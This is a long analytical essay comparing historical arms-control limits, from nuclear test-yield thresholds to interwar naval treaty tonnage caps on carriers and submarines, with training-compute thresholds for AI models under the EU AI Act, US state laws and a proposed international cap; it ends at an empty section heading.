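The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the yield of tests, but not of weapons in service. Hafemeister's *Summing Up* lists several American weapons that entered the arsenal after the limit took effect in 1976 and were too powerful to test at full yield. They include the W78 missile warhead of 1980 (335 kilotons), the B83 bomb of 1983 (1.2 megatons), the W87 of 1986 (300 kilotons) and the W88 of 1988 (475 kilotons, or 455 in the fuze study). The W88 is still in service, and the NNSA, the US agency that maintains the warheads, has completed an upgrade of it.

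*Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (Marsh, 1993), a report for the US Navy, explains that a laboratory certifying a warhead must state its yield within a small range, as well as confirm that it will explode. For some designs, the United States had avoided this difficulty by conducting larger tests before a limit on test yields took effect in 1976. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves*, General Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the US Atomic Energy Commission while the limit was being negotiated, recalls pressing for such tests. After 1976, designers could test a weapon at reduced yield and calculate its full yield using what they had learned from earlier explosions. Marsh judged their record of predicting yields remarkably good, at least for the part of a warhead that sets off the main explosion.

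The 150-kiloton limit did change how Americans tested. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) shows that tests between 1980 and 1984 clustered just below the limit, with another cluster between 5 and 15 kilotons. But it estimates that certifying even a modestly improved warhead required about ten tests, and the United States was conducting about twenty a year.

Supporters valued the limit for its effect on a first strike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes a link between the power of reliable, tested warheads and the ability to strike first. How much that link mattered depended on accuracy:

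- With the Titan's CEP of 1,300 metres, a 150-kiloton warhead has about a 1% chance of destroying a 2,000 psi silo.
- With the Trident II's CEP of 100 metres, it has about an 85% chance.

The same limit would have severely restricted silo-killing warheads in 1963, but it restricted them only weakly by 1990, when the Trident II entered service. It probably mattered more to a country with less accurate missiles, which is consistent with Sykes's view that the limit held back Soviet warheads.

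The Office of Technology Assessment credited the test treaties with environmental and arms control benefits, but found they had not stopped either side from developing new types of weapon. Von Hippel and colleagues wanted a one-kiloton limit on tests, with perhaps one test a year of 5 to 15 kilotons to check existing warheads. With ten tests needed to certify a warhead, this would have made new designs above a few kilotons very slow to develop.

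The weapons laboratories opposed tighter limits because they wanted those new designs. C. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos told Congress in 1985 that the United States might need warheads that could burrow towards buried command posts or disable mobile missiles. Von Hippel and colleagues mostly agreed with the laboratories about what testing made possible, but thought such weapons would make both sides more willing to fire first in a crisis.

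A cap on missile flight tests would have come closer to limiting accuracy. Engineers need repeated flights to improve a guidance system and trust it, and a rival can count launches from abroad. In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed allowing each side only a few long-range missile tests a year, as part of a larger package that Moscow rejected within days. That autumn, as Bunn and Tsipis recount, the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system, and simple calculations suggested that America's silos were no longer safe.

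## Recognising power that moves to uncounted weapons: from battleships to carriers and submarines

Accuracy made nuclear missiles more dangerous without changing the yield that the treaty limited. Between the world wars, naval power instead moved from one type of ship to others. The naval treaties limited battleships most tightly, but within twenty years aircraft carriers and submarines mattered more. The treaties limited carriers loosely and did not limit submarine tonnage until 1930.

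### Carrier limits and the 10,000-ton gap

The 1922 treaty, printed in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, allowed the United States and the British Empire 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers each, Japan 81,000, and France and Italy 60,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the same 5:5:3 ratio as for battleships, equal to five, five and three carriers of 27,000 tons, the normal maximum size. To stop countries from building battleships with flight decks and counting them as carriers, the treaty limited carriers to guns of 8 inches or smaller, with no more than ten 8-inch guns each.

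The delegates knew they were guessing about carriers. They classed every carrier afloat or under construction in November 1921 as "experimental", so its owner could replace it at any time, whereas a battleship could not be replaced until it was twenty years old. As Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) points out, the treaty limited carriers but not their aircraft, so a navy could put as many aboard as it could operate and replace them with better ones every few years.

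The definition of a carrier left another gap because it covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). A navy could therefore build any number of smaller carriers without using up its allowance. Japan began one, the *Ryujo*, at about 8,000 tons in November 1929. Five months later the London treaty closed the gap with a new definition that covered any warship designed specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (text on NavWeaps).

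The *Ryujo* now counted against Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit, so its designers added a second hangar to carry more aircraft. This made the ship top-heavy, and Japan had to rebuild it soon after completion. Japan declared its two big carriers at 26,900 tons each and the *Ryujo* at 7,100 tons, which left 20,100 tons. It therefore planned its next two carriers at 10,050 tons each. By the time it finished them the treaties had lapsed, and they weighed about 16,000 and 17,000 tons.

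The 1930 treaty left other ways around the carrier limits. Each of the three largest navies could fit landing decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers. For the United States, that was 80,875 tons, or 60% of its carrier allowance. American designers drew up plans for such ships, but no navy built one. Japan gained more by building submarine tenders that its shipyards could quickly turn into carriers. One of them became the *Shoho*, which fought in the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942.

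### Battlecruisers finished as carriers

In 1922 the United States was building six battlecruisers, fast ships with battleship guns and thinner armour. The treaty required it to abandon four, and it converted the other two into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the *Akagi* and *Amagi* for conversion, but an earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* in the shipyard in 1923, so Japan converted the battleship *Kaga* instead. Britain turned two lightly armoured wartime battlecruisers, the *Courageous* and *Glorious*, into carriers.

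The U.S. Navy's history of the treaty calls these conversions a perhaps unintended consequence of the limits on battleships. The hulls made good carriers. The *Lexington* could reach 33 knots with its battlecruiser engines and had room for more than 80 planes. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) points out that the two American ships would have become battlecruisers without the treaties. The article compares how the American and British navies adopted aircraft, and van Tol was a US naval officer who had worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

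The carrier limit also affected American designs. After the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the United States had 69,000 tons of its allowance left on paper. In 1927 a Navy board recommended five small carriers of the *Ranger* design, each planned at 13,800 tons, which would use up the remainder exactly. The *Ranger* proved unsatisfactory and the Navy built only one. It then ordered two carriers of about 20,000 tons and fitted a smaller one, the *Wasp*, into the remaining tonnage.

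### More planes from the same deck

The first American carrier, the *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that carried about 14 planes. Captain Joseph Reeves took it over in 1925 after teaching tactics at the Naval War College, where war games had suggested that the number of planes in the air at once mattered most. Reeves had the crew launch and land planes faster and park them on the flight deck. Within a few years the *Langley* was operating as many as 42 planes.

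Parking planes on deck during landings depended on a barrier across the deck, which stopped a plane that missed the landing wires from running into those parked ahead. According to Naval Gazing (2025), American carriers could then hold more planes than fitted in the hangar, while the British, who had formed their habits when aircraft were more fragile, still kept theirs below. The *Langley* tripled its air group without gaining any treaty tonnage.

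The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes a January 1929 exercise in which the US Navy tested its two big carriers around the Panama Canal. Admiral William Pratt, commanding the attackers, sent Reeves ahead with the *Saratoga* and a single cruiser. Before dawn on 26 January, Reeves launched 70 planes about 140 miles from the canal. They surprised the defenders, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed two sets of locks and put the canal out of action. The big guns of the time could reach about 20 miles, so the planes could threaten an area roughly fifty times as large.

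The carriers themselves did badly. Soon after the launch, the defenders' battleships came upon the *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" it, and a submarine then "sank" it again. The defenders' *Lexington* had strayed within 15 miles of battleships hidden in a squall. It should have counted as sunk, but the umpires called it damaged so that it could stay in the exercise. Pratt thought the canal would have been worth losing the *Saratoga*. In a Caribbean exercise the following year, the *Lexington*'s planes surprised the *Saratoga* and *Langley* and put both out of action. By then, according to *Carrier Evolution VI*, the Navy had begun to treat a carrier and its cruisers and destroyers as a single high-speed striking force.

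Better planes then let the same ships do more. The torpedo bombers of 1929 flew at about 115 miles an hour and had a range of some 360 miles, while those on the *Saratoga* in August 1942 flew at about 270 miles an hour and had a range of more than 1,000. Bombs improved too. Van Tol notes that in the 1920s naval planes could not carry a bomb able to sink a large ship, and that a torpedo attack was close to suicidal. In 1942 American dive-bombers wrecked four Japanese carriers at Midway with bombs of up to 1,000 pounds, and that August the *Saratoga*'s planes sank the *Ryujo*.

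The *Saratoga* was still listed at 33,000 tons in 1942, as it had been in 1929. Weighing the carrier in both years would have done little to explain the difference in its military power.

### Submarines built to fight warships

Britain failed to get submarines banned in 1922, and that year's treaty didn't limit their number or size. Like other small warships, they could carry guns of up to 8 inches, and France built one, the *Surcouf*, with two 8-inch guns. The 1930 treaty limited most new submarines to 2,000 tons, with an exception for the *Surcouf*. It also limited the United States, Britain and Japan to 52,700 tons of submarines each, the only type of ship for which Japan won full equality.

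The American and Japanese navies both expected their submarines to scout ahead of the battle fleet and attack enemy warships. But Hall, in a history of the naval talks, recalls that Britain's battle fleet had been useless against the German submarines that attacked merchant ships in the First World War. The 1930 treaty tried to prevent a repetition by forbidding submarines to sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. In most conditions, lifeboats did not count as a place of safety. This rule was meant to be permanent, although the rest of the treaty was due to expire.

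Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Admiral Thomas Hart ordered American forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". HistoryNet reports that the submarine campaign started poorly because the standard American torpedo often ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode, and many captains trained in peacetime were too cautious. In the first thirteen months, about 350 patrols sank 725,000 tons of merchant shipping, or some 2,100 tons per patrol. The average rose to about 4,300 tons in 1943 and 5,200 in 1944. By then the Navy had repaired the torpedoes, replaced the overcautious captains and learned to read the codes that Japan's convoys used.

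Japan began the war with about 60 submarines, close to the 56 that the United States had in the Pacific. It lost 128 during the war for what the Naval History and Heritage Command calls "meager results", while the Americans lost 52. Japan kept sending its submarines mainly against warships, and one sank the American carrier *Yorktown* at Midway. Japan was also more vulnerable to attacks on its shipping. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *War Against Japanese Transportation* judged that no other major power depended so heavily on ocean shipping. An equal limit on submarines therefore favoured Japan's enemies, however good each side's boats were.

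### The change in the American fleet

The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-* gives the number of American ships in service.

| Type | July 1922 | July 1930 | December 1941 | August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 19 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| Fleet carriers | 0 | 3 | 7 | 28 |
| Escort carriers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 71 |
| Cruisers | 12 | 20 | 37 | 72 |
| Destroyers | 103 | 103 | 171 | 377 |
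| Submarines | 82 | 81 | 112 | 232 |

The table counts the *Langley* only from 1924, although it entered service in 1922. Escort carriers were small and slow and carried perhaps a third as many planes as a large carrier, so the last column overstates the growth in carrier strength. Even so, the Navy went from five battleships per carrier in 1930 to more fleet carriers than battleships in 1945.

Japan changed sooner. The 1922 treaty let it keep ten capital ships, and it had not yet completed a carrier. It had three carriers by 1930 and ten by December 1941, when it still had ten battleships, so the battleship count in a naval yearbook would have shown almost no change in twenty years.

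### What sank Japan's ships

After the war, a committee of American army and navy officers tried to find out what had sunk each Japanese ship. The table gives the committee's results, taken from ibiblio's *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*. The percentages are shares of all Japanese losses, including those to accidents and to other Allied forces.

| Cause | Warships, tons | Share | Merchant ships, tons | Share |
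|---|---|---|---|---|
| American submarines | 540,000 | 27% | 4,780,000 | 55% |
| American aircraft alone | 836,000 | 43% | 2,363,000 | 27% |
| American aircraft with other weapons, or of unknown service | 148,000 | 8% | 133,000 | 2% |
| American surface ships | 278,000 | 14% | 43,000 | 0.5% |
| American mines | 18,000 | 1% | 592,000 | 7% |
| All other causes | 146,000 | 7% | 708,000 | 8% |

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), a separate American study by civilian officials, reached similar results. It attributed about 52% of the tonnage lost among Japan's carriers, battleships, cruisers and destroyers to aircraft, 29% to submarines and 14% to surface ships, which sank most of theirs at night. Of the merchant tonnage sunk or put out of action, it attributed 54.7% to submarines and about 31% to aircraft. The Survey was set up to study air attack,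 so it had some reason to favour aircraft, but it still credited submarines with most of the merchant losses.

These figures contain known errors. The Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee's *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947) leaves out merchant ships under 500 tons and a few losses whose cause the committee could not establish. According to HistoryNet, it also missed some larger ships. On Eternal Patrol's *Sinkings by Submarines* reports that the committee credited the submarine *Albacore* with a small vessel it did not sink and failed to credit it with two others that it did sink. The Naval Submarine League's *U.S. Submarine Mining Successes During World War II* notes that the committee attributed five ships to mines laid by submarines without naming the boats.

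None of this is likely to change the ranking. The committee marked some of its judgements as only probable, but these made up less than 5% of the merchant tonnage credited to American submarines. Counting the missing small ships would probably raise aircraft's share, since the Strategic Bombing Survey says land-based planes sank many vessels under 500 tons.

The committee also measured warships by weight but merchant ships in gross tons, which measure a ship's enclosed volume. Its grand total of 10.6 million tons therefore adds two different units, and the table's warship and merchant figures are best read separately.

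Ship losses also understate the submarines' effect on Japan's economy. Japan began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and acquired another 4.1 million, but by the end it could use little more than a tenth of its starting tonnage. It also lost 17% of the supplies it shipped from home for its army in 1943, and 50% in 1945, according to the survey.

Japan's two best battleships made little difference. Each was 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, more powerful than any American battleship, but carrier planes sank both. Although Japan had more heavy ships than the Americans at Midway, its whole fleet turned back after losing four carriers.

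### Did the limit on battleships cause the shift?

One explanation is that the limit on battleships pushed money and talent into carriers. The historian John Kuehn, a former naval aviator who studied the Navy's General Board, makes the main version of this argument. Pearlman (2010), in the review *Agents of Innovation*, accepts Kuehn's counterintuitive conclusion that freezing battleship construction left the US Navy stronger by 1941. The treaty also froze new bases in much of the western Pacific. An American fleet would have to cross the ocean without ports to repair or refuel in, so the admirals wanted carriers and long-range submarines.

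Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the best-known American history of the naval war, thought the treaties had been a mistake. According to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Morison called disarmament a delusion that left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and believed the Navy would have been better prepared without any naval treaty. Morison's and Kuehn's views are partly compatible, because Morison was thinking chiefly of islands that the Navy could not fortify and Kuehn of the ships it learned to design. They still disagree about whether the Navy as a whole gained.

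Van Tol doubts that the treaties held American carriers back. Congress did not want to spend money on the Navy in the 1920s, and he finds no compelling evidence that it would have paid for more carriers without the treaties. In 1930 the United States had used only about half of its 135,000-ton carrier allowance, so money was a tighter constraint than the treaty. However, he thinks a battleship race with Britain might have used up the money for carriers and planes, which gives Kuehn's argument some support.

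Comparing navies helps test the explanations. If the limit on battleships had been enough to produce strong carrier forces, navies under similar limits should have developed them too.

- Britain had the same allowances as the United States and in 1930 had six carriers to America's three. But the air force controlled its naval planes from 1918 until 1939, preferred long-range bombing and opposed larger air groups at sea. Britain also could not afford to replace its early carriers, which restricted what its planes could do.
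- Italy could have built 60,000 tons of carriers and completed none before or during the Second World War. France, with the same allowance, completed one slow ship.
- The Soviet Union never joined the Washington system. It had no carriers in 1941, but it had the world's largest submarine fleet, and it had begun four battleships of about 59,000 tons.

Equal limits therefore produced very different navies. The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country had little shipbuilding experience and its most likely wars were on land. Still, the Soviet Union was a major power free to choose its ships, and it decided to build battleships.

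The treaties did matter in the United States and Japan. Without them, the *Lexington* and *Akagi* would not have existed as carriers, and neither country was likely to have ordered carriers of that size in the early 1920s. The large American ships let Reeves and Pratt experiment ten years before the Navy had comparable new ones. Construction after the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 suggests that admirals had not given up on the battleship. The United States finished ten new battleships during the war years. Japan's two giant battleships together weighed 128,000 tons, more than one and a half times the carrier tonnage the treaty had allowed Japan.

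Aircraft would have threatened battleships even without the naval treaties. On 10 December 1941, Japanese land-based naval bombers sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya, losing four planes. No treaty limited those bombers. The treaties did have some influence on their development, because Japanese officers had wanted long-range planes partly to make up for the ships that the treaties denied them. But engines were improving in every country, mostly for reasons unconnected with the treaties.

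Aircraft would probably have overtaken the battleship even without a treaty, but the limits probably brought the change forward by several years in the two navies best placed to use it. The limits mattered less to the submarine's success. Germany had already shown in 1917 what submarines could do to merchant shipping, and the success of American submarines in the 1940s depended more on working torpedoes and codebreaking than on a cap on battleships.

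### What an observer could have noticed by 1930

An official reviewing the treaty in 1930 would have had some useful evidence that power was moving to carriers. The *Langley*'s air group had tripled, and anyone could have counted the planes in a photograph of its flight deck. The *Saratoga* had sent 70 planes against a target at seven times the range of a battleship's guns. The Japanese had begun the *Ryujo*, a carrier just small enough to escape the treaty's definition. This was perhaps the clearest sign, because a navy short of money does not usually design a cramped ship to fit an exemption unless it expects that type of ship to be worth having.

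The negotiators at London acted on some of this when they closed the exemption and capped submarines. They could also have asked each navy to report how many planes its carriers could launch in one strike and how far those planes could fly. Those figures would have shown power rising while tonnage stayed the same. Only the range would have been hard to verify.

The same official would have had good reasons not to dismiss the battleship. Battleships had caught both big American carriers in the 1929 exercise, and no plane had sunk a modern battleship that was under way and shooting back. Hall's broader criticism is fair: the whole system was vulnerable because it did not cover every technology. But in 1930 nobody could have known how much weight to give planes that did not yet exist.

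The war of 1914–18 had already provided much stronger evidence about submarines. Delegates in 1930 knew that submarines would target merchant ships, since they wrote a rule to protect them. Yet the United States and Japan spent much of the conference arguing over cruisers with 8-inch guns. In the Second World War, all American surface ships together, including cruisers, sank about half as much Japanese warship tonnage as submarines did, and almost no merchant ships.

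## Defining and counting training compute

A delegate at the 1930 London naval conference could have counted the planes on a carrier's deck, but nobody can tell what an AI model will be able to do by looking at its parameters, the numbers that make it up. Its developer finds out by testing the finished model, and the tests can miss some abilities. A government that wants earlier warning has to count something else, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the developer's chips carry out while setting the parameters.

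### Why lawmakers chose it

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the fullest case for this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models that took more compute to train tend to be more capable. Developers have to plan for the chips they need, so they can estimate the total before training starts. A company that rents out chips could check the figure without seeing how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Displacement appealed for much the same reasons in the 1920s.

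Heim and Koessler accepted that other measures, such as tests of what a model can do or the number of people who use it, follow risk more closely than compute, but these come too late for an early warning. They therefore wanted to use compute first, to pick out the models worth examining, and then capability tests, to decide which safeguards a developer needs.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds general agreement among researchers that compute thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own. One reason is that a developer can now get better answers from a model by using more computation each time it runs, and none of the regimes Ansari compares imposes any duty based on this inference compute.

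*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers can be sure they will cross a threshold only one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The run usually takes two to four months, so a regulator would still hear well before release.

### From chips and days to FLOP

The simplest way to calculate training compute is to multiply four numbers:

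C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's top speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips reach. U is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range for U.

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming that they ran for 70 days at 40% of that speed, the total is

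16,384 × (70 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues estimate that the main training run used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation would give 2.0 × 10^25 at 20% utilisation and 5.9 × 10^25 at 60%. All three figures are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26, so classifying this model doesn't require knowing the exact utilisation.

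Larger data centres make the thresholds easy to reach. In July 2024 xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. At 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month.

A second method starts from the model instead of the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters. For Llama's 405 billion parameters, a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

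A regulator can use one method to check the other. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean. The Commission's guidance lets developers use either method, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That is close to the accuracy of calibrated seismology for nuclear yields.

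The formula also needs a definition of one operation, much as the test ban needed a definition of a kiloton. Chips can work with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and each halving roughly doubles their speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. This seems reasonable for the usual formats, because Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same FLOP count at 16 and 32 bits perform almost equally well. Their treatment of BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions, is less convincing. They suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to about 0.16 for such models, but they derive that figure from energy savings, not from a count of operations. A developer that used it could train a model with 38 times as many parameters on the same data before reaching the threshold.

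### The thresholds in law

All the compute thresholds in law are triggers. The table also includes the 2023 US order. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes it as the first working compute threshold.

| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 | Cap or trigger | Other tests and main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Trigger | No revenue test. Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft |
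| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | In force | Trigger | All developers publish a report on each model and disclose serious incidents. Those with revenue over $500 million also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Signed, applies from 1 January 2027 | Trigger | Same revenue test. Large developers publish safety protocols |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Signed, applies from 1 January 2027 | Trigger | Same revenue test. Large developers need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
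| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Trigger | Report training plans, test results and the security of the model's parameters to the federal government |

The EU presumes that a model above its training-compute threshold has capabilities as advanced as any on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, and can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The duties for models above the threshold apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to examine models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

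The American states added a test of company size. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the heavier duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and have to publish little more than a basic report on it. The legislators foresaw something like this and wrote that further legislation might be needed later to cover smaller companies.

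The final version of New York's RAISE Act copied California's definitions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in compute costs. The final version dropped the cost test. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) regards the three state laws together as a national standard in practice, because developers release their models across the whole country.

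These thresholds catch few models so far. In the summer of 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that a handful of models were above 10^26, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The EU also has a lower threshold for whether a model counts as "general-purpose", a status that brings lighter duties such as documentation. The Commission set it at 10^23 FLOP after estimating the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 0.75 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission based the threshold on existing models, as the naval negotiators had done with cruisers.

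### What goes into the total

Developers train a model in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In *fine-tuning*, it learns from chosen examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers also train on *synthetic data*, which is text that another model generated.

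Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance had measured only that stage, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1%; 14% was the highest figure they knew of for a large model. They also pointed out that companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. Their point that fine-tuning adds little compute was soon outdated. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages, mainly to improve its reasoning. The California and Illinois laws explicitly count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

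The EU's legislators also included synthetic data. The European Commission then had to turn a sentence in the law's preamble into rules, which it published in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines start from the principle that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Joint Research Centre study starts from a narrower principle, and the two documents differ in places.

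| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Writing synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Count, including text it discards | Leave out |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | Leave out | Leave out |
| Earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Count all of them | Count a shared base once. If existing models become parts of a larger one, count only the largest |
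| Training a bigger "teacher" model that the new model imitates | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

Erben and colleagues count a computation if it changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. They exclude the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic data because any developer could reuse that data, though they admit that the AI Act's preamble suggests counting it.

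The second question matters a lot for systems that learn by practising. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the work. Reinforcement learning in language models is similar, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them.

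The Commission excludes public synthetic data because nobody can reliably separate it from the rest of the internet. It excludes failed experiments because they help the model only through the lessons researchers learned, and safety testing because it adds no capability. Excluding the compute used to train teacher models is harder to defend. A small model can learn a good deal by imitating one trained with a hundred times the compute, yet the count includes only the small model's own training and the compute used to produce any private text the teacher generated for it.

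Training compute is just as hard to count when developers reuse models. Erben and colleagues imagine combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. Adding up their compute gives 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, while counting only the largest gives 10^25, the European one. They recommend counting only the largest for convenience, since combining models rarely multiplies their abilities, but acknowledge that a developer could use this method to hide compute.

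The Commission normally treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would instead have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning.

### One model on both sides of the line

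Suppose a developer uses 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It uses another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data with an older model, then discards three-quarters of that text. Failed experiments use a further 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Counting rule | Total | Over the EU's line of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7.0 × 10^24 | No |
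| Everything that updates the parameters | 8.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Commission's guidelines | 10.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Commission's guidelines, if the developer publishes the synthetic data | 8.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Every operation the chips performed | 13.6 × 10^24 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. The fourth row is the oddest, because the developer could escape the presumption by posting its training data on a public website. An honest estimation error could also let it escape, since 10.6 × 10^24 is within 30% of an estimate of 8.2 × 10^24.

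The European and Californian rules can also produce different totals. If the developer had used ten times as much compute for everything, its total under the Commission's rules would be 1.06 × 10^26. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total there is 8.2 × 10^25, which is below the state's threshold.

AI developers will have reasons to make arguments about training compute like Britain's about the water in the *Nelson*'s hull. Erben and colleagues expect every definition of training compute to encourage training methods that comply with the letter of the rule but evade its purpose.

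The exclusions also make the figure harder to check. A data centre's owner knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can at best calculate the total in the last row from that. The owner cannot tell which of those operations were experiments and which trained the model. The naval treaties similarly made a ship's weight harder to check by leaving out fuel.

Outsiders can still estimate an upper limit on training compute from a company's chips. If those chips could not have performed 10^25 operations in the time available, the model is below the threshold under any counting rule. Erben and colleagues suggest further checks, including a register of large clusters, protection for whistleblowers, and a closer look at any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. They doubt that regulators could check thoroughly without new laws or international agreements, and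 it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand records from companies that rent out chips.

### Proposals for a real cap

Some researchers want an international agreement that would forbid training above a set number of operations. The most detailed figures come from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its draft agreement contains three lines:

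- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model.
- Anyone training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring.

People could go on using models that already exist, however large.

The Washington negotiators set their battleship cap just above existing ships, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set its proposed cap on training compute, 10^24 FLOP, well below what frontier models use. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute would be enough to train a superintelligence, and that some current models may already be close to dangerous abilities. It cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B,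 both of which would exceed the cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars.

The team also allowed for the time governments would need to agree, which it guessed would be one or two years. It cites research suggesting that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent pace is faster. At a threefold annual fall, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years later would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, so developers could by then train models better than DeepSeek-R1 even under the cap.

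That trend is the main objection to any fixed cap, and the institute proposes to address it by restricting research as well. Under the draft, monitored developers could use only training methods that existed before the agreement. If the ban on new methods held, 10^24 FLOP would mean roughly the same thing from year to year, which was never true of a tonnage limit. But inspectors can find a building full of chips much more easily than a better algorithm, so the compute cap would depend on a research ban that is very hard to verify.

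The team set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP for practical reasons. It wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and a single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 290 days to reach this one. The team says it was less concerned with making the 10^24 cap easy to enforce. A group with 16 H100s, the size at which the draft would start monitoring a cluster, would need 730 days to reach the cap with the chips running at top speed throughout, and the team thinks others might notice a run that long. At 40% utilisation, the run would take five years.

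## Testing training compute against what AI models can do

A threshold in FLOP is useful only if models trained with more compute can usually do more. That depends on two relationships. Training compute predicts very well how accurately a model guesses the next token in a text, but that accuracy predicts much less well whether the model can solve a physics problem or break into a server.

### Compute and prediction error

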